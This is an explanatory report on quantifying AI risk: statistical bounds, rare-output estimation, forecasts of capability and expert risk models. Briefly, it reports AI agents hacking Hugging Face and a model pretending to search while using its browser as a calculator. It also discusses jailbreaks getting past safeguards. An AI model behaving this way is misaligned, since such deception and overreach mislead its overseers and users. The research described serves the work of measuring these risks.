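One complaint about most prudent estimation is that the confidence level is arbitrary. When there are no defaults and borrowers are independent, grade A's bound is 0.09% at 50% confidence and 0.86% at 99.9%. Pluto and Tasche prefer moderate levels, partly because the usual alternative, averaging past default rates, also has a sizeable chance of underestimating the PD. British regulators required banks to use an upper bound but let each bank set the confidence level. Tasche reports that banks and supervisors often discuss the choice.

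Critics also find the estimates too conservative. The 90% bounds for the three grades imply 3.9 defaults next year, after a year with none. In the example with three independent defaults, even the safest grade gets an estimate of 0.83%, although only 0.375% of all borrowers defaulted. Pluto and Tasche suggest keeping the ratios between the grades but scaling the estimates down until their average equals the bound for the whole portfolio. That gives 0.65%, 0.74% and 1.01% for the three grades.

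A scaled bound is still a bound, but a developer weighing the cost of safeguards against expected losses needs an average of the possible probabilities. Tasche's Bayesian estimator provides one. As in the Jeffreys test, the bank updates a prior distribution with k defaults among n borrowers, but it then uses the mean of the updated distribution as its estimate. If the prior treats every PD from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the prior gives more weight to high PDs, in proportion to 1/(1 − PD), the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 1). For the 300 borrowers in grade C, both formulas give 0.33%, less than half the 90% bound.

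This removes the need to choose a confidence level, but the bank now has to choose a prior. In one sense, a bank that used confidence bounds had already chosen one, because Tasche proves that when defaults are independent, those bounds are percentiles of the posterior distribution under the second, more pessimistic prior.

With enough data, the prior hardly matters. For 1,000 independent borrowers and one default, the estimate is 0.20% whether the prior allows PDs of up to 100% or only up to 2.5%. For an AI model with one harmless year, the prior determines almost everything:

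| Prior for the yearly chance of a catastrophe | Estimate after one harmless year |
|---|---|
| Weighted towards high values | 50% |
| Anything from 0% to 100% equally likely | 33% |
| Anything from 0% to 10% equally likely | 4.9% |
| Anything from 0% to 1% equally likely | 0.5% |

The last two priors averaged 5% and 0.5% before the year began, so a year without harm barely changed them. Anyone who uses such an estimate should publish the prior with it, because most disagreement about the estimate will be about the prior.

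A developer can also use a partial prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) starts from the engineers' confidence that a car meets its design goal. Suppose a developer is 80% confident that a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is at most 0.01% per trial, and assumes the worst about the other 20%. It then needs 157 harmless trials, instead of 299, to be 95% confident that the chance is no more than 1%. If it starts out only 50% confident, it needs 296, so the prior barely helps.

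### Outcomes that safeguards hide

A bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, the bank turns down the 200 with the worst scores, and 8 of the other 800 default. The 1% default rate applies only to the people the bank accepted. The 200 it rejected might have defaulted at 5% or 50%, and the bank needs to know which before it relaxes its rules. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of them and accepting the losses.

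When an AI developer's safeguards block a request, nobody learns what the person would have done with the answer. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with a weapon, the safeguards stop 990 of them, and no catastrophe follows. If attempts are independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of catastrophe is 0.3% per attempt for the model with its safeguards. Only the ten attempts that got through test the model without safeguards, so its bound is 26%. Those ten are also an unrepresentative sample, because people who get past safeguards are probably more skilled than those who don't.

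The lower of the two bounds applies while the safeguards stay as they are. The higher one matters if someone steals the model's weights or finds a reliable jailbreak, or if the developer wants to loosen the safeguards because nothing has gone wrong. A developer can't let a random sample of attackers past the safeguards to measure the risk without them, so the closest substitute is an uplift trial with an unrestricted version of the model.

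### Near misses

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, but counting them can leave the upper bound on the risk of catastrophe almost unchanged. That risk is the chance of a near miss multiplied by the chance that a near miss turns into a catastrophe. Suppose a million attempts produce 40 near misses and no catastrophes. The chance of a near miss is then about 40 in a million, and the 95% upper bound on the chance that one turns into a catastrophe is 7.2%. Multiplying these gives a bound of 2.9 in a million, almost the same as the 3 in a million that the developer would get by ignoring the near misses and counting only attempts and catastrophes.

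Near misses improve the estimate only if the developer has separate evidence about how often they turn into disasters. It might get some by recreating them in a closed environment and letting them continue. The developer also has to decide which incidents count as near misses. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which could have been a near miss for a loss of control, or a case of cheating that would never have led to anything worse. A rise in recorded near misses may just mean the developer has got better at noticing them.

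### From frequent outputs to rare ones

Researchers can estimate the probability of a rare event much more easily when the event is something a model writes, because they can run the model as many times as their budget allows. These estimates matter because safety training only makes bad outputs rare. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that events too unlikely to appear in testing will still occur because people use these models so heavily.

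One approach splits a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this approach to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They run a set of random prompts, keep those with the worst results, generate similar prompts that do at least as badly, and repeat. If three rounds each keep the worst tenth, and a fifth of the final set is bad enough to count, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02%. The method can work with as few as 200 runs. But the estimates varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in ordinary use.

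In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. A query that a model normally refuses may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, so each query has its own probability of producing one. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries will contain worse ones. They use extreme value theory to predict that the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant ratio each time the number of queries grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend it to the size of the deployment.

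Suppose the highest probability is typically 0.01% in a set of 100 queries and 0.1% in a set of 1,000. The negative logarithm has gone from 9.21 to 6.91, a ratio of 0.75, and the forecast applies that ratio again:

| Queries | Negative logarithm | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
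| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

The tests of the method used 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Most measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than judging whole answers.

The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by far more than a factor of ten. In most of these errors, the forecast and the true value were both very small. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was off by a factor of 250 on average and underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. In a smaller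 test, which sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword, the average error was only a factor of 1.5.

These results are useful to a developer that wants to know whether a problem absent from a small trial will appear after release. But the tests covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, while popular models handle billions of queries. They also relied on the mix of queries staying the same, but attackers change their queries when the old ones fail. A harmful answer is only one step towards a catastrophe, so a developer would still have to estimate the chance that someone could act on it.

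Later work suggests that the mix of queries is especially important. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of a harmful answer directly. They sampled answers from a deliberately unsafe version of each model, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This let them measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. When they tried 25 rewordings of one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% for the worst wording.

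They then used estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded queries to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This supports the general idea of forecasting from measured probabilities, but the second set came from the same source and was little more than twice as large as the first, so the experiment did not test extrapolation over several orders of magnitude.

Angell and colleagues also found that more sampling can reverse a ranking. With a single answer to each of 313 harmful queries, Llama-3.1-8B looked about as safe as Qwen2.5-7B. After 10,000 answers per query, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries and Qwen to 64%. A bank that pools its grades has to assume that its ranking is right. Here, a ranking based on one answer per query would have been a poor basis for pooling.

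The best method also depends on which errors are worse. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared ways to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in small language models. Their own method often did best when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but an older method that tended to overestimate could beat it when they penalised underestimates much more. Some methods failed to find any example of the event and returned an estimate of zero, which makes a logarithmic score infinite. They designed a proper score that stays finite, so that researchers can still compare these methods with others.

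### Checking forecasts against real use

OpenAI has compared forecasts of misbehaviour with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and they used the rate of each kind as a forecast. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after the model's release.

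The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) predicted the direction of changes better than their size. Across several releases, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they got the direction right 84% of the time. The median error was a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they did better for behaviours whose rates changed a lot.

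Williams and colleagues also estimated an upper bound on how often unanticipated kinds of misbehaviour occur. They checked about 700,000 replies from real use and found no new kind. If they could have counted on spotting a single case, the 95% bound for one kind of misbehaviour would have been about 0.0004%. They instead assumed that they would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds, which raised the bound to 0.00286%. At a billion replies a day, a behaviour just below that bound would still occur more than 28,000 times a day.

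Replaying conversations is unlikely to help with rarer failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

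## How forecasts of AI capability have turned out

Unlike estimates of catastrophic risk, forecasts of AI capabilities can often be checked within a year or two. A forecast can get the order or timing of events wrong, or it can be too confident, so that the outcome falls outside the range the forecaster called likely. Most forecasts recorded in advance are about benchmark scores, and only a few are about the thresholds in safety frameworks.

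### How forecasters arrive at a number

One way to forecast a model's capability is to plot existing models' test scores against the computing power used to train them, then extend the curve to a model that hasn't been built yet. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers some way behind the leaders, bases a safety rule on such curves. Before scaling up, a developer must convince an outside reviewer that the next model won't cross a dangerous threshold without the right safeguards. The developer must also repeat its full evaluation whenever effective training compute has grown fourfold, and at least every six months, because developers can also improve a model after training.

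Forecasters can also reduce each model to a single number, since scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried two such numbers. One was a weighted combination of benchmark scores, which in earlier research explained about 80% of the variation between models. The other was the Arena rating. They forecast in two steps:

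capability = a × release date + b

benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^−(c × capability + d))

They fitted the straight line to record-setting models only, and the S-shaped curve to all models. They tested the method on a total of 38 models by predicting the scores of newer models from those of older ones. The typical error was 8 percentage points with the combined score and 9.5 with the Arena rating. Predicting directly from training compute gave an error of 12 points. Release date may work better than compute because it reflects improved methods as well as larger scale. But some test periods lasted only two months, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

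Forecasters usually just extend the trend in METR's time horizons, which METR publishes for both 50% and 80% success. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year, according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adopted doubling times of 4 to 4.5 months. In a year, a five-hour horizon would grow to 16 hours if it doubled every seven months and to 40 hours if it doubled every four.

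Other forecasts rest on expert judgement. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) answered questions about AI, climate and other subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than the rule.

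### Predictions and outcomes

In mid-2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Many of them considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The 2022 tournament included a question about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

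Two sets of forecasts from early 2025 cover some of the same tests. Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated from earlier models, while the AI Digest surveyed 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the survey with the results. SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, Cybench uses hacking tasks, OSWorld uses simple computer tasks, and FrontierMath uses very hard mathematics problems. RE-Bench has seven machine learning problems, and a score of 1 means a model matches human experts.

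Other forecasters predicted time horizons. The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and a commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) read a forecast for the end of that year off one of its charts. The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra made a prediction in January 2026 and reviewed it a month later in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of a standing panel of experts.

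In an earlier round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems. The median expert estimate was 20% by 2030, according to the news site Aigazine, and 60% by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published its AI agents' solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

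| Forecast | Made | Due | Prediction | Outcome | Expected progress was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Steinhardt's contest | Mid-2021 | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| MMLU, Steinhardt's contest | Mid-2021 | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too slow |
| Olympiad gold, superforecasters | 2022 | July 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened | Too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | Too fast |
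| Cybench, Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | January 2026 | 66% | 82% | Too slow |
| RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | January 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 | Too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified, AI Digest survey | Early 2025 | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Cybench, AI Digest survey | Early 2025 | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| RE-Bench, AI Digest survey | Early 2025 | End of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
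| OSWorld, AI Digest survey | Early 2025 | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| FrontierMath, AI Digest survey | Early 2025 | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Rises in three OpenAI risk levels, AI Digest survey | Early 2025 | End of 2025 | 60%, 65% and 30% chances | All three rose | Too slow |
| 80% time horizon, *AI 2027* | April 2025 | End of 2025 | 4 hours | 1.5 hours at most | Too fast |
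| Millennium Prize Problem, expert panel | Autumn 2025 | 2030 | 20% chance | Happened in 2026 | Too slow |
| 50% time horizon, Cotra | January 2026 | End of 2026 | 24 hours | 12 hours by February | Too slow, in Cotra's view |
| 80% time horizon, expert panel | Spring 2026 | End of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Almost certainly too slow |

The survey's forecasters mostly got the order of the benchmarks right. They expected the highest score on SWE-bench Verified, followed by Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. Cybench finished about one point ahead of SWE-bench, and the other five pairs were in the predicted order, so Somers' D is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Pimpale and colleagues also wrongly ranked SWE-bench above Cybench.

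The forecasts were less accurate on timing. Models reached 82% on Cybench about six months earlier than the curves implied by Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts, and were about three months late on SWE-bench. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, but this happened about a year sooner. The RE-Bench comparison is a little unfair to them, because their forecast assumed little effort to get the best out of each model, and the score that matched experts covers only five of the seven problems.

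That early result was still inside their 95% range, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033. A range of nearly eight years is likely to contain the outcome, but it is of little use to a developer planning safeguards. Cotra's range was narrower, with the middle 60% of the forecast running from 15 to 40 hours. By February 2026, Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

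The expert panel's forecast nearly came true while the survey was still open. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April, and on 8 May METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Extending the trend from 3.1 hours puts that between October 2026 and February 2027, depending on the doubling time. The experts must therefore have expected either a sharp slowdown or trouble with longer tasks.

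Of these forecasts, the survey's questions about OpenAI's risk levels come closest to the decisions in a safety framework. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity from low to medium, 65% for the same change in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by saying 50% each time. We can't measure how well they ranked the outcomes, because an AUC needs at least one case in which the event didn't happen. The survey also asked about persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

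Many respondents doubted that a model could help anyone develop a new kind of threat. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but OpenAI's definition of high risk also covered meaningful help for people with basic training, and respondents underestimated the models' ability to provide it. Experts on biological risk made a similar mistake in a separate study, which the next section covers.

### Where the methods break

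METR's tests became too easy for the best models in early 2026. Only 19 of its software tasks would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. METR put the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the faster pace. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

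Saturation also makes it hard to score the forecasts. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used a shared capability score to predict a time horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos before METR had tested it. The method fitted 14 earlier reasoning models closely (R² = 0.977). But the prediction fell at the limit of what METR could measure, so METR's tests could hardly show whether the forecast was good or much too low.

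In the same set of predictions, Cotra did better at forecasting the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no maximum score. Cotra expected the best model to score 169 at the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra later reached 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), and newer models have since overtaken it.

Even without saturation, the level of a time horizon is less certain than its trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's figures to allow for errors in its estimates of how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error the size of the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. With a four-month doubling time, a forecast of when models will reach a given horizon could therefore be off by almost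 five months, even if the trend is right.

A steady trend may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who fits a trend line to the easier range will overestimate progress in the harder one.

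Changes in training methods can speed up or slow down progress. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models that had improved through larger-scale initial training. They warned that progress might speed up because OpenAI's o1 had introduced a different approach, training models to reason at length before answering. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. So far, progress has sped up instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's November 2026 estimate that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

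Some abilities appear suddenly even when general progress is smooth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers. Models became much better at this when prompted to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, partly because the choice of measure can create them. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get every one right. As its success rate per step rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%. Tracking the success rate per step would give warning of a jump that looks sudden when only finished tasks are counted.

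The hardest problem is that a safety threshold may describe something no test measures. RE-Bench is meant to measure how well AI can do AI research, but its problems are well defined and give quick feedback. In forecasts METR (2025) published, both experts and superforecasters thought that AI beating people on RE-Bench would tell them little about whether AI would triple the pace of AI progress. They thought they would learn more if models outperformed researchers on open-ended, month-long projects.

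METR has since added tasks that need more judgement. The full title of its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Staff did rate the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Ratings like these are difficult to extrapolate from because nobody knows how far apart they are.

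### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, depended on a capability forecast. It required evidence of a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model trained with up to six times the tested model's effective compute would still be below the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this, and wrote that its "current techniques aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions".

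In its revised policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it had used observation and rough predictions, and it dropped the requirement for a fixed buffer. The company thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. It also extended the time allowed between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing.

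How safe it is to drop the buffer depends on the pace of progress. If effective training scale grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months, well within the old sixfold buffer. At twice that pace, it grows ninefold in six months, so a model could exceed the buffer before the next scheduled test. The company was honest to drop a number it could not justify, but developers still need some idea of how far a model might advance between tests, especially when progress speeds up.

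### How much independent evidence there is

The table has 16 rows, but they don't amount to 16 independent tests of forecasting. Several rows have the same outcome, and one advance can affect many tests. For n forecast errors with an average correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent errors is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.3, 16 forecasts carry as much information as 2.9 independent ones, and even 160 would carry only as much as 3.3. Nobody knows the true correlation, but around three independent forecasts fits the history. Language models improved unexpectedly fast in 2021 and 2022, reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and progress sped up again from late 2025. Most of the large errors in the table follow one of these developments.

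How well calibrated the forecasters in the 2022 tournament look depends on whether the results they forecast are treated as independent. Superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that models went on to reach on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, and 2.3% to the Olympiad gold medal. If the four results were independent, the chance of all of them would be about 1 in 32,000, and the superforecasters would look very poorly calibrated. But if the gold medal would only have happened along with the other three results, the chance of all four is 2.3%, or 1 in 43. For the experts, who gave higher probabilities, the corresponding figures are 1 in 500 and 1 in 12.

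Many respondents to the AI Digest survey gave 80% intervals, and across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 intervals contained the right answer. This is limited evidence of good calibration because the intervals covered only five answers. If one more model had done unexpectedly well on Cybench, dozens of intervals would have missed the answer at once. For the annual revenue of AI companies, only 58% of the intervals contained the answer.

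Forecast errors can also be linked across successive releases. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both exceeded its author's expectations, as did Opus 4.6 after them. Waiting for more results helps only slowly. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that of the 111 questions about AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019, only 69 had resolved clearly by June 2023.

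With so little evidence, one approach is to correct a forecaster's stated range with a formula. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published audit of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), widens the ranges around those forecasts by adapting a correction from finance called the deflated Sharpe ratio. If a trader tests 200 worthless strategies on past prices, the best of them will typically look about 2.7 standard errors better than nothing, purely by luck. The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for this by marking down a strategy's results according to how many strategies the trader tried.

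The adaptation is weak. The formula requires the number of alternatives a forecaster tried, which forecasters rarely disclose, and a record of past performance, which Saks has to construct. It also assumes that results are independent and come from a stable process, and Saks concedes that AI progress meets neither condition. Before calculating anything, Saks predicted that the method would make one forecast's range at least 2.3 times as wide, but it made the range only 1.285 times as wide. Saks blames the prediction rather than the method, but nobody knows how wide the range should have been, so the result can't show which was wrong. The new ranges are therefore not good evidence about AGI forecasts. Saks's simpler proposal, to score a forecast as originally published and only against what happened afterwards, is sound.

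### Do forecasters expect progress too late?

Of the 16 forecasts in the table, 11 expected slower progress than occurred, three expected faster progress and two were about right. If the 14 errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, at least 11 would be on the slow side only 3% of the time. But if the errors reflect just three independent surprises, all three would be on the slow side one time in eight. Forecasts probably do tend to expect progress too late, but the evidence is weaker than the count suggests.

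Repeated revisions of long-range forecasts to earlier dates also suggest that forecasters started out too cautious, since each year that passes without an event should push its expected date slightly later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the date by which surveyed experts expected full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between two surveys. The AI Futures Project moved one of its forecasters' median dates for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. These revisions aren't independent of the table, though, because many respond to the same advances.

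There are clear exceptions, especially in 2025. *AI 2027* expected 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the summer of that year, but the best score was still 80.9% in December. Planned Obsolescence reports that Cotra's predictions for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research by 2028, partly because progress that year had not been unusually fast.

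Forecasters can also overreact to a surprise. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the record score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 25%. The survey's median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it.

The participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less by 2024 than it did, and they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. A developer therefore can't correct AI forecasts by assuming that people generally underestimate technological change. It would have to estimate the correction from AI forecasts alone, and the record so far contains only a few independent surprises.

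The direction of error also depends on whether the forecast is about tests or ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with the length of tasks that models complete inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A forecaster can therefore predict benchmark gains too late and practical ability too early. Before moving its forecasts earlier to allow for past errors, a developer has to decide whether its threshold is more like a benchmark or ordinary work.

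## Estimating the probability of harm from experts and risk models

A developer that correctly forecasts when its model will be able to help a novice make a virus still has to estimate how likely that help is to cause an epidemic. No AI-enabled catastrophes have occurred, and the upper bounds on probability that can be calculated from zero events are usually too loose to help. Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have a similar problem, because reactors rarely melt down. They list the events that would lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each and multiply the probabilities. Where data are missing, they ask experts. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years for a 1990 study of five American plants.

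### Multiplying along a chain

Suppose analysts want to know how much AI adds to the risk of ransomware attacks on a region's hospitals. They estimate each step for criminals without AI, then again for criminals with a capable model. These figures are invented:

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks attempted per year | 10 | 15 |
| Attacker gets into the network | 10% | 20% |
| Once in, spreads without detection | 20% | 30% |
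| Having spread, shuts down patient care | 5% | 10% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.01 | 0.09 |

No single estimate more than doubles, but successful attacks become nine times as frequent, going from one a century to one every eleven years. If each attack causes $50 million of damage, AI adds 0.08 × $50 million, or $4 million, to the expected annual loss.

Errors multiply too. If all four estimates in the last column are 50% too high, the result is five times too high. Suppose the analysts are 90% sure that each estimate is within a factor of two of the truth. For n steps, the 90% range for the result extends in each direction by a factor of about

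2^√n if the errors are independent, or 2^n if they all go the same way

With four steps, these factors are 4 and 16. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the range is 0.02 to 0.36 attacks a year. If the analysts have misjudged criminals' skill in general, the range is 0.006 to 1.4. For more complicated ranges, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each step, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the products gives the uncertainty.

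Each probability also has to be conditional on success at the earlier steps. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled, with an 80% chance at each of four steps, and the other half have a 20% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying that across the four steps gives 6%. But 21% of attackers would complete all four, because those who get past the first step are mostly skilled.

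Splitting an attack into more steps isn't always better. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that small steps are easier to estimate and to match with AI tests. But analysts who spell out every step will miss some routes to success that an expert judging the whole attack might have allowed for.

### From benchmark scores to cyber risk

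SaferAI, a French AI risk management nonprofit, has tried to connect benchmark scores to chains like this. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), covered one step, in which a criminal group that has already got into a large company creates and deploys malware. The researchers told cybersecurity experts that the group had a 25% chance of succeeding without AI, then showed them five tasks from the hacking benchmark Cybench, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of succeeding if that was the hardest task its AI could solve.

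The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what was asked. The experts worked in two groups. One thought that a model able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the other thought such tidy puzzles were weak evidence about real malware. A trial with people doing realistic malware work might settle this disagreement, but better benchmark scores wouldn't.

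SaferAI's later study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), modelled nine complete attack scenarios. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage per success. For one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, nine experts used a version of the Delphi method, in which they answered separately, discussed their reasons and answered again. Each expert was asked for 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. Each run of their simulation took all its estimates from one expert, so that a pessimist's high estimates stayed together.

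In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of 2025 increased the estimated risk. The human experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't go above 100%. Some answers were hard to make sense of. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the study's baseline for attackers without it. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They are more hopeful about comparisons, such as which stages of an attack AI helps with most.

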